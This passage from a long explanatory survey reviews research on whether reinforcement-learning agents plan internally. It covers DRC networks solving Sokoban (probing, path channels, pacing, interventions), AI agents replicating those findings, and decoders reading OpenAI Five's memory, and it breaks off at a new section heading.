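2. A stack of recurrent layers, which also have one cell for each square, updates its memory. Each cell combines the picture with its own memory, the memories of neighbouring cells and the output of the layer below.
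3. The whole stack repeats this update several times with the same weights. Its top layer feeds back into its bottom layer between repeats.
4. A small final network reads the whole grid and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the value.

In the notation DRC(D, N), D is the number of layers in the stack and N is the number of repeats, or ticks, before each move. DRC(3,3) performs nine layer updates in sequence for each move, and DRC(1,1) performs one. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

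Each update passes information between neighbouring squares. To spread information faster, the network also computes averages and maximums over the whole board and sends them to every square. Nothing in the design predicts the next board or compares possible moves.

### How well does it have to play?

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with other networks, including I2A, ATreeC and VIN, on Sokoban levels that none of them had seen in training. I2A simulates possible futures with an explicit learned model. ATreeC and VIN have no such simulator, but their architectures imitate planning algorithms (tree search in ATreeC and repeated value updates in VIN).

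| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | 14% | 96% |
| CNN, a plainer feedforward network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3), recurrent but without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

I2A had scored 90% in its original study. Guez and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their fixed set of training levels and partly to training I2A's model from scratch alongside the policy. Even so, a built-in model or planning structure evidently did not guarantee good play.

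The DRC's 99% is hard to interpret because the ResNet reached 96%. The ResNet is a feedforward network that processes each picture once and keeps no memory, so it cannot carry a plan from one move to the next. The scores don't show whether most of these levels can be solved without planning or the ResNet does enough planning afresh in each pass. As part of their method for making harder levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased at every step. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels, which is another reason for caution.

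The medium set contains only levels that a memoryless network failed to solve in ten attempts. In a replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% of easy levels and a ResNet solved 97.9%. On medium levels the gap grew to 17 percentage points, at 76.6% and 59.4%. Recurrence and memory therefore seem to matter more on harder levels, but the comparison slightly favours the DRC because the medium set excludes levels that a memoryless network could solve.

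On the hardest set, Guez and colleagues' larger DRC(9,1) solved 80% of levels in less than 48 minutes. An explicit tree search that used a small DRC to suggest moves solved 94% but took ten hours.

The DRC's speed of learning is more impressive than its final score. After 20 million steps it solved 80% of test levels, more than three times as many as any competitor. Guez and colleagues had proposed efficient learning as a sign of planning, but the DRC may also have learned quickly because its grid-shaped memory suits a game played on a grid. When they replaced it with a flat memory, the network performed poorly even though it was still recurrent.

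### New levels and extra boxes

A network that has memorised its training levels should do much worse on new ones. Guez and colleagues measured this by training DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. The share of levels solved fell by 6.5 percentage points from training to test levels for DRC(3,3) and by 33.5 for DRC(1,1).

The larger network memorised less, even though it had about 300,000 more weights. This may be because its extra computation lets it learn a procedure that works on any layout, while the smaller network has to rely more on features of particular levels. Guez and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained both networks to imitate an expert, so it did not depend on learning from reward. The result is good evidence against memorisation, but it does not establish planning, because good local rules about corners and corridors would also carry over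 to new levels.

"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" tested networks trained on Sokoban levels with four boxes on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1), compared with 34% for I2A in its original study. Extra boxes add possible obstructions and make the order of pushes more important, so a rule that treated each box separately should fail more often. However, the board stayed the same size, and a network might solve many of these levels by resolving small conflicts between boxes as they arise.

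I2A consults an explicit model, yet it had the larger loss in this test and generalised less well than the agent without one. Good generalisation and having a model are therefore separate properties.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by making trained networks stay still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. With this extra time, DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network without a grid did not improve, so not every network with memory benefits from extra time.

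Extra time may still have helped the DRC only by letting information spread further. In DRC(3,3), the nine updates before a move can carry detailed information a distance of about nine squares. That is enough to cross the board in a straight line, but a route around walls may be longer. If the network works outward from a target, marking every square from which a box can reach it, more time would let it mark more squares even if it never compared two plans.

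Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps let their DRC(3,3) network solve an additional 4.7% of levels, though the improvement was slightly smaller at 16 steps. The levels it solved only with extra time tended to have longer optimal solutions. However, the time it needed did not correspond to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. If the network does search, the levels that are hard for it probably differ from those that are hard for A*.

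Extra thinking time also made the agent less greedy. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps earlier on average when it had no thinking time. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that with thinking time the agent placed the first three boxes later but the fourth one earlier, so it delayed its early rewards and finished the level sooner.

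In one level, the agent without thinking steps first pushed the wrong box, and a later push blocked another box from its target. With thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them. Part of the average improvement came from stopping the agent from making a fatal move in its first few steps. But even without thinking steps, the first box took more than six steps on average to reach a target, so the delay alone cannot explain all the later successes.

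The benefit of extra computation time appeared early in training, mostly within the first 70 million of two billion steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learned better heuristics for the medium levels and no longer needed the extra time. If so, the same agent may use heuristics on familiar problems and compute for longer on difficult ones.

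Extra thinking time sometimes made the network fail at a level it could otherwise solve. The researchers adapted the network to levels from other collections and found one that it could solve only after 128 thinking steps. But it could solve another with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more. A search algorithm that kept its best plan so far would not lose a solution by continuing to search. The network had not been trained to wait that long, so its memory may have drifted into states that training had not prepared it for.

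### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes paced, walking in a loop back to where it had started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it was gaining time to compute before making a move it could not undo, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. A six-step loop therefore lowered its score by 0.6 points, more than half the reward for placing a box.

The timing of the agent's loops is consistent with planning. Most of the 13,702 loops on medium levels began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops.

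To test the idea more directly, the researchers waited until the agent was about to begin a loop of N steps and made it stand still for N steps instead. If the loop were a habit triggered by the position, the agent should begin it as soon as it could move again, since the board would look the same. If the loop served to gain time, standing still should make it unnecessary.

In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as after the original loop for at least 30 steps, which is enough to solve half of the easy training levels. It made no new loops during the next N steps in 82.4% of cases after standing still, compared with 98.8% after a real loop, so standing still was a good but imperfect substitute for looping.

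Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with an action for standing still. As they lowered the penalty for this action from 0.1 to 0.05 points, the agent stood still more often, but the total time it spent standing still or walking in loops remained roughly constant. It apparently needed about the same amount of time and spent it in whichever way was penalized less. Some pacing has no such use. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it often walks in circles until time runs out.

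Comparing the DRC with the ResNet helps test whether the loops are simply left over from incomplete training. The ResNet plays worse than the DRC but almost never paces. It has no memory, so a loop would bring it back to the same picture and the same choice, and it could get stuck. Training evidently removes loops when they do enough harm. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that it would probably have removed the DRC's loops too if they had been even moderately harmful overall.

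Taufeeque and colleagues also used the ResNet to argue that the DRC needs time for more than moving information across the board. The ResNet can combine information from a much larger area in a single pass, yet it plays worse. The DRC also computes averages and maximums over the whole board, which reach every square quickly. The researchers call this weak evidence, and a board-wide average cannot convey much about the details of a winding route.

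The agent also makes mistakes that a thorough search should catch. In one level, it keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. In another, it takes three steps along one of two equally good routes, then turns back and takes the other. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the behaviour strongly suggests a search that improves with computation. Their caveat about multi-step heuristics still applies, because an agent that relied on such heuristics could also benefit from waiting and pace to gain time.

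## What happens inside an agent that solves Sokoban?

The DRC's behaviour does not show whether it searches or applies multi-step heuristics, so researchers have also studied what it computes while it waits. Its grid-shaped memory makes it unusually easy to inspect. Bush and colleagues studied a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of new levels. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, which are the obvious place to look for anything the network records about that square.

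### Two forecasts for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network planning in Sokoban would keep track of two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right. The box's current square and the next one then have the push direction "right". The square where the box stops has "never", unless the agent moves the box again later. These labels can't be read off the board because they depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers let the agent finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

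For each of the five labels, the main probe computes a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers. It predicts the label with the highest sum. The probe has only 160 weights, the same ones for every square, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The baseline probe uses the picture of the board instead of these numbers.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives all five labels equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect probe. These are the scores, with ranges across the three layers:

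| What the probe reads | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Network, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Picture, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network, 3×3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Picture, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The low baseline is expected, since the picture of a single square contains almost no information about where a box will go. The larger patch doubles the baseline's score but raises the network's only slightly, so the network has evidently gathered the relevant information from the rest of the board and stored the result at the square concerned.

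To test whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than their baseline. The plan is therefore more like a map covered in arrows than a list. It shows where each box will go, but often not which path the agent will follow first.

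### How the arrows change

When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels in which they could watch these paths develop. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew during the same tick.

Some paths also changed. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced those arrows. In other levels, the routes for two boxes initially led to the same target, and then one switched to a different target.

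To measure the improvement over many levels, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks in all three layers, so the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour more closely. They treat the scores as a measure of the plan's quality, but strictly the scores measure how settled the plan is, since an agent that settled on a bad route would also become easier to predict.

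A test on variants of the Cutoff levels, in which a nearby box can block a corridor, links the growth of the arrows to success. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels with no thinking time. To do the same, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. During those steps, a path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the arrows changed so that the agent would push the nearby box out of the way.

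The procedure also worked on boards unlike any in training. The network planned routes on boards with five or six boxes, and on boards with the agent removed. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route in all five levels they illustrate. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it updated its plan in three of five levels and kept the longer route in the other two. A search that kept comparing routes should have found the shortcut, so they suggest that the network may mark some routes as complete and stop working on them.

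### Redrawing the arrows

To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each label, and the researchers added that list to the network's 32 numbers for a square:

g′ = g + w

Here g stands for the numbers at the square and w for the probe's weights for the desired label. Adding the weights for "never" should erase an arrow, and adding those for "left" should draw one pointing left.

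They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short one. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route and drew one arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with weights from untrained, random probes:

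| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, so disturbing the short route in almost any way sometimes sends the agent down the long one. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The trained probes were far more reliable, and the arrows on the rest of the board usually changed to match the new route.

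The method could also improve the agent's play. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 Cutoff levels. Drawing an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that pushed the nearby box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise fail, as extra thinking time normally does.

### Training and other networks

If the network uses these arrows to plan, they should appear in training at about the same time as the benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate arrows also solved more additional levels when given five thinking steps. However, a network improves in many ways early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

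Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a memoryless ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. The paths became more accurate from block to block, as they do from tick to tick in the DRC. Box routes were clearest around block 10 and the agent's own path around block 16, so the network seems to plan the box routes before the agent's moves. Interventions worked best in the first block. The ResNet had a complete plan by block 10 in only two of the four levels illustrated. These results, which they call preliminary, suggest that a feedforward network can build a plan across its layers.

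They also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in random mazes while ghosts chase it. Preliminary probing results suggested that this agent plans too. Mini PacMan also takes place on a grid, so these results do not show whether a network without a spatial memory would learn the same method.

### A plan, but was there a search?

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on another DRC(3,3) and interpreted the results more cautiously. They took the method of probing square by square from Bush's team, and the two teams shared an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

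Taufeeque and colleagues found that adding a fixed multiple of a probe's weights made their agent act at random. They instead made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for the desired behaviour above a threshold α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

In this formula, h is the network's activity, p is the probe's weights and h·p is the probe's current score. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. The researchers applied this at individual steps and checked whether the agent did what they had written in:

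| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Success, any alternative | Success, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box push | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target it will fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column counts a success if at least one of the alternatives worked. The researchers added this column because the agent would not follow an edit that would push a box against a wall from which the box could never reach a target.

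Editing the agent's own moves had little effect here but worked over 90% of the time for Bush's team. The two tests differ in several ways, but later work on the 2024 study's network suggests one reason for the different results. The parts of the network that represent the agent's path affect its choice only when it is not pushing a box. In Bush's levels the agent was walking toward the boxes, so these parts affected its choice.

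Taufeeque and colleagues described their results as conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but as "very little evidence in favor of search". They saw the arrows for one box change from one route to another, but they could not find several plans represented at once, or anything like a value for each plan for choosing between them. They could easily decode the network's estimate of its total reward, but the network probably computed it by counting the squares the agent was going to cross.

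The researchers also tested whether the procedure depends on board size. The final part of the network accepts only 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls, so they replaced it with a rule of seven adjustable numbers that combines readings of the next action from every square. The altered network solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, some with more than four boxes. As with the earlier tests on new levels, local rules could explain this result as well as search.

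Bush and colleagues had interpreted changes of route as evaluation, and growth from both ends as parallel bidirectional search. But "parallel" in their examples mostly means that routes for different boxes grow at the same time, whereas Taufeeque's team was looking for rival plans and a way to choose between them. A network could extend four routes at once without comparing two ways to move the same box. It could also abandon a blocked route because of a rule that erases arrows next to walls. To find out whether such a rule was responsible, researchers needed to know how the network draws and erases arrows.

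### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of this in their 2025 study of the same network, presented at ICLR 2026. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, viewed across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. They read the plan without probes by inspecting every channel, and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, carry parts of it. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

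Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. The short-term channels hold the first push while a long-term channel holds the second, which moves into a short-term channel once the agent has made the first.

The network builds and changes paths with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours, in the same way everywhere on the board. The process has four parts:

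1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the picture switch on path channels around boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels copy a value to the next square. In a "right" channel, one kernel copies it one square to the right, which is where a push would take the box. Another copies it one square to the left, extending the path backward from a target. Weaker kernels connect one direction to another, so paths can turn but tend to go straight.
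3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend paths also spread these negative values back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. **Competing.** On each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest one wins.

The extending kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they are the partial transition model that the researchers found in the network's weights.

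### One box on a small board

The following board has a box (B), a target (T) and two walls (#). The dots are floor.

```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  B  .  #  .
3    .  .  #  .  .
4    .  .  .  T  .
5    .  .  .  .  .
```

The box is at (2,2), meaning row 2, column 2. Pushing it right to (2,3) would make the level unsolvable because the box would be stuck there. Walls would block it on the right and below, and the agent couldn't stand in those squares to push it left or up.

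A simplified trace shows how the network could avoid this. Each round stands for one or more updates, and the trace leaves out paths that approach the target from other sides.

| Round | Starting from the box | Starting from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Right" and "down" switch on at (2,2) | "Right" switches on at (4,3), since a push right from there reaches the target |
| 2 | "Right" extends to (2,3) and "down" to (3,2) | "Right" extends back to (4,2) |
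| 3 | The wall at (2,4) produces a negative value that erases "right" at (2,3) | "Down" at (3,2) leads into "right" at (4,2), so the two paths join |
| 4 | The negative value spreads to (2,2) and weakens "right" there | The joined path strengthens "down" at (2,2) |

Now the two directions compete on the box's square. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.5 and the wall has reduced "right" to 0.2. If each direction subtracts half of the other's value, "right" falls to 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 and "down" to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The remaining path is down, down, right, right.

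The agent also has to get into position to push the box. The channels for its own movement copy the box's path, shifted by one square, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. They then extend a path from the agent to that position. Other channels pick out the first move on this path, and the network outputs it as the next action.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these parts by changing them. On a board with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down, both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" compete, both routes stayed active.

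To test pruning, the researchers used a 20×20 level in which a path extending back from the target ran into a wall. Normally, the negative value at the wall erased the end of the path, and the network found another route. When the researchers made that value positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, on paths that had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure makes sense because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

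They also measured how much the network relies on path channels to remember its plan. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the channels recompute their values from the latest picture. This reduced the share of medium levels solved by:

- 57.6% when they erased all 59 path channels
- 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels
- 41.3% when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random

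The last figure shows that erasing path channels has a larger effect than erasing the same number of other channels. But the network still solved many levels without this stored plan, perhaps because it could rebuild enough of a plan at every step.

Knowing the mechanism also helped Taufeeque and colleagues fix a failure. On a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, the paths faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed, which is understandable for a network trained only on 10×10 boards. The agent solved the level after they strengthened the kernels that maintain and extend paths. They give the factor as 1.4 in their main account, but their appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

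Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same structure. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had kernels that extended paths in both directions, and most showed the same pattern of competition. The method is simple and misses or mislabels some channels, so the counts are approximate. The original network developed its competition between directions after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training.

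### Does this count as search?

The mechanism includes much of what Taufeeque's team could not find in 2024. The network represents competing routes for the same box at the same time and can choose between them. It also works from both ends, since its weights contain separate forward and backward kernels. Bush's team was therefore right about the bidirectional growth, and the route changes they saw have a cause inside the network.

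The way the network chooses a route is less like a textbook search. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a board where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, because its straight final stretch reached the target with a stronger value. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

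The network normally takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects first. It does not compare the lengths of finished routes, even though every step reduces its reward.

The network arguably meets all three of Bush's conditions for planning, including evaluation, because the kernels represent where a push would take a box and erase routes that run into obstacles. It only partly meets the 2024 definition of search, which requires picking the best of many plans. It checks whether a route is possible, but nobody has found it computing how good a complete solution would be.

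Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They compare the values in path channels to a value function, but acknowledge that these values do not reflect the penalty for each step. The label fits only if spreading values and suppressing weaker ones counts as reasoning about a goal.

The explanation is also incomplete. It accounts well for how the network finds a route for one box, but not for how it decides when to switch between boxes, and the order of pushes often makes a level hard. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason. Multi-step heuristics may therefore still contribute to the agent's play, especially in coordinating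 several boxes.

### Can AI agents find the same thing?

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (October 2026) tested whether AI agents could repeat Bush's discoveries. Stephen Chung also co-authored Bush's paper. The test used Station, an environment in which several language-model agents run experiments, write papers and read one another's work. Six agents were given a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. They had no internet access or human help.

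Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 76%. They did best at using probes to find representations of future moves, and less well at explaining how plans develop or at steering the network. Other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%. A language model graded the reports, and one of the original paper's authors, who checked six of them, agreed with 64 of its 66 judgements.

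The original paper was already public, so the language models may have been trained on it. But some of the weaker systems used the same models, so that is unlikely to explain most of Station's success. The result is therefore a modest independent check on the probing findings.

The agents did not discover that the network plans both forward and backward. Du and Chung attribute such gaps to the agents' difficulty in building on their earlier discoveries. Their failure is little reason to doubt the finding, because the weights of five separately trained networks contain both forward and backward kernels.

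## Do agents in larger worlds represent their own future?

A Sokoban network sees the whole board and stores its plan on a grid that matches the squares. In larger games, an agent may see only part of the world, act thousands of times, and store its memory in a single list of numbers with no spatial layout. Researchers can still train probes to predict from those numbers what the agent will do, but it is harder to tell whether a successful probe is detecting a plan or just a good description of the present situation.

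### OpenAI Five

The best-known case is OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five heroes start from bases in opposite corners of a map. To win, a team must get past the towers that guard the paths, or lanes, and destroy the main building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which five copies of one recurrent network, an LSTM with 4,096 memory units, control one hero each. Each copy chooses an action about 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. The network learned by PPO in self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. It has no explicit world model and does no search, though hand-written rules handle a few decisions, such as which items to buy.

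In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. All of these games drew from a pool of 17 of Dota's 117 heroes.

The final discount factor was 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, giving rewards a half-life of nearly ten minutes. But gradients went back only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so credit over longer periods had to pass through the value function. To test whether such long horizons helped, Berner and colleagues continued training an agent that had been trained with γ = 0.9993, using higher discount factors. Its win rate rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, though the gains became smaller.

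The agent also received frequent rewards during the game. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying a tower between 2.25 and 4.5, and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero lost 1 point for dying. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only winning and losing. The agent learned much more slowly, but it eventually beat a hand-coded opponent consistently. It played less effectively at the start of the game and learned to coordinate fights near the end, when the reward was closer.

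### Giving up a lane

In Dota, each team has a "safe lane" that is easier for it to defend. OpenAI (2018) reported that an earlier version of the system repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to control the enemy's, a tactic professional players had adopted only in the previous few years. The agents also gathered to attack towers when they could have been collecting gold. OpenAI took these sacrifices of early gains as a sign that the system was optimising over a long horizon.

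The second example is less impressive given how the agents are rewarded. Under the weights that Berner and colleagues list, destroying even the least valuable tower earns every hero on the team 2.25 points, as much as a hero earns for collecting 375 gold. An agent that passes up gold to attack a tower may be trading a small reward for a larger one a minute later.

Giving up a lane is better evidence, because the agent earns nothing directly for controlling the enemy's lane. However, at the start of each training game, the researchers assigned heroes to random lanes and penalised them for leaving. This gave the agents experience of line-ups they might not have tried otherwise.

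In either case, a value function that assigns a high value to controlling the enemy's lane would be enough to produce the strategy. Berner and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether the agent plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

### Predicting events beyond the training data

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks, called hidden-state decoders, to predict future events from the memory of the agent's LSTM. These events included kills, deaths, arrivals at places on the map, and the destruction of particular buildings. The building and location decoders did not affect the agent's training, so any information they extracted from its memory was there because it helped the agent play.

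The decoders needed labels for events that might be minutes away, but the training system cut each game into slices of 34 seconds, or 256 steps. Raiman and colleagues solved this in the same way that TD learning handles distant rewards. The label for an event is

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is therefore 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ for each step further back. The decoders' discount factor was 1 − 1/900, much lower than the agent's. If the event falls outside the slice, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice takes the place of the missing label.

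Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds, or 450 steps. The correct label is γ⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The slice ends after 256 steps, when the tower is still 194 steps from falling, and a well-trained decoder would then output γ¹⁹⁴ ≈ 0.81. Discounting this over the 256 steps gives 0.75 × 0.81 ≈ 0.61, which matches the correct label even though the slice does not contain the fall.

An output of 0.61 could mean that the tower will certainly fall in a minute or that it has a 61% chance of falling immediately, so these outputs are not probabilities.

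Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using memories from different stages of the agent's training. The decoders could predict correctly further ahead with memories from later stages, and the researchers concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds in advance. That is 14 to 43 times as long as the gradient window.

### An attack on the middle towers

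In the first game against the human team OG, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack OG's towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, its heroes were about to attack them. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside OG's base, which the heroes attacked 29 seconds later.

The ideal decoder output is 0.63 for an attack that is certain to come in 55 seconds (about 413 steps) and 0.79 for one that is certain to come in 29 seconds. The decoders can therefore predict a target well before the heroes reach it, and in this game they predicted the second target while the first was still standing.

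The situation on the map may have made both attacks likely, even though they look like a two-stage plan. A commentator without access to the network could make the same forecast, because a strong team that has gathered in the middle will probably attack the nearest towers and, if it wins there, will probably continue toward the base.

The forecasts also changed when the situation did. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy hero arrived to defend it. Berner and colleagues describe a similar case from the first game. When two heroes began attacking a tower, the prediction that they would help destroy it rose, then fell to zero after human players chased them away. Computer-controlled units destroyed the tower half a minute later, so the decoder was evidently tracking what these heroes would do and not just whether the tower would fall.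 But the agent could see the enemy arrive, so a forecast based on the current situation alone should have changed too.

### What would rule out the simpler explanation?

The decoders also predicted when the enemy would destroy one of the agent's own buildings. The enemy carries out these attacks, so they cannot be part of the agent's plan. This shows that an agent's memory can contain information about the future that is not about its own intentions. Predictions of the team's own objectives stopped improving after about 10,000 saved versions of the network, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end of training, at 56,000.

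One useful control is a decoder given only the agent's observations, like the picture-only probes in Sokoban. In a game with hidden information, the decoder should also be given past observations, because the agent's memory might help a decoder only by recording where the enemies were last seen. Raiman and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

Even a good baseline could not settle whether an agent represents its own future. The network computes its memory from past observations, so a sufficiently powerful decoder given the full history could always predict the future as well as one given the memory. The comparison shows how much of the computation needed for prediction the network has already done.

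A stronger control would be to intervene on the memory, as in the Sokoban experiments, by changing it so that the decoder predicts an attack at the top of the map and checking whether the heroes go there. Raiman and colleagues did not try this. Their results show that OpenAI Five's memory contains usable information about events up to 90 seconds ahead, but not that this information affects what the heroes do.

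### Forecasting agents that do and don't plan

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared four agents in Sokoban and included an observation baseline. MuZero and Thinker plan with an explicit learned model, and Thinker also learns how to use its model. The other two agents were the DRC and IMPALA. IMPALA is a model-free network with no memory, and the researchers classed it as non-planning.

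For each agent, predictors were trained to forecast the next five actions from the current board and action. The predictors were then given extra information from inside the agent, which was the move sequence its search had examined most often for MuZero, and activations for the DRC and IMPALA. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

With MuZero's plan, accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent, this would mean predicting each action correctly 83% of the time without the plan and 97% with it. This gain was not guaranteed, because MuZero searches again after every move and can abandon its earlier plan. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement.

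The DRC's and IMPALA's activations improved predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Bush's later interventions support the first explanation for the DRC. But IMPALA's activations helped too, so a gain over the observation baseline is by itself weak evidence of planning.

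The predictors also had to forecast whether, within five moves, the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square that had no effect on the game. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA did not help with these forecasts, probably because representing the square would not have improved the agents' play. The plans of MuZero and Thinker did help, because the researchers had trained these agents' world models to predict the whole image. A decoder may therefore miss an event that the agent is about to cause if the event does not affect the agent's reward.

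Chung and colleagues then trained a separate world model, ran the DRC or IMPALA in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This method uses no information from inside the agent, yet it worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. An accurate simulator makes an agent that follows simple reflexes as easy to forecast as one that plans, so we can infer little about how an agent chooses its actions from how predictable it is.

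However, action forecasts from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from explicit plans when the world model was worse. The researchers degraded the model in three ways: they shrank it, made a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random, or displayed the agent in slightly wrong positions. A faulty simulation can put the agent in situations it never met in training, where it may behave differently than in the real game. By contrast, the agent tends to follow its explicit plan even if it made that plan with a faulty model. For forecasts about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

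### Foraging in ForageWorld

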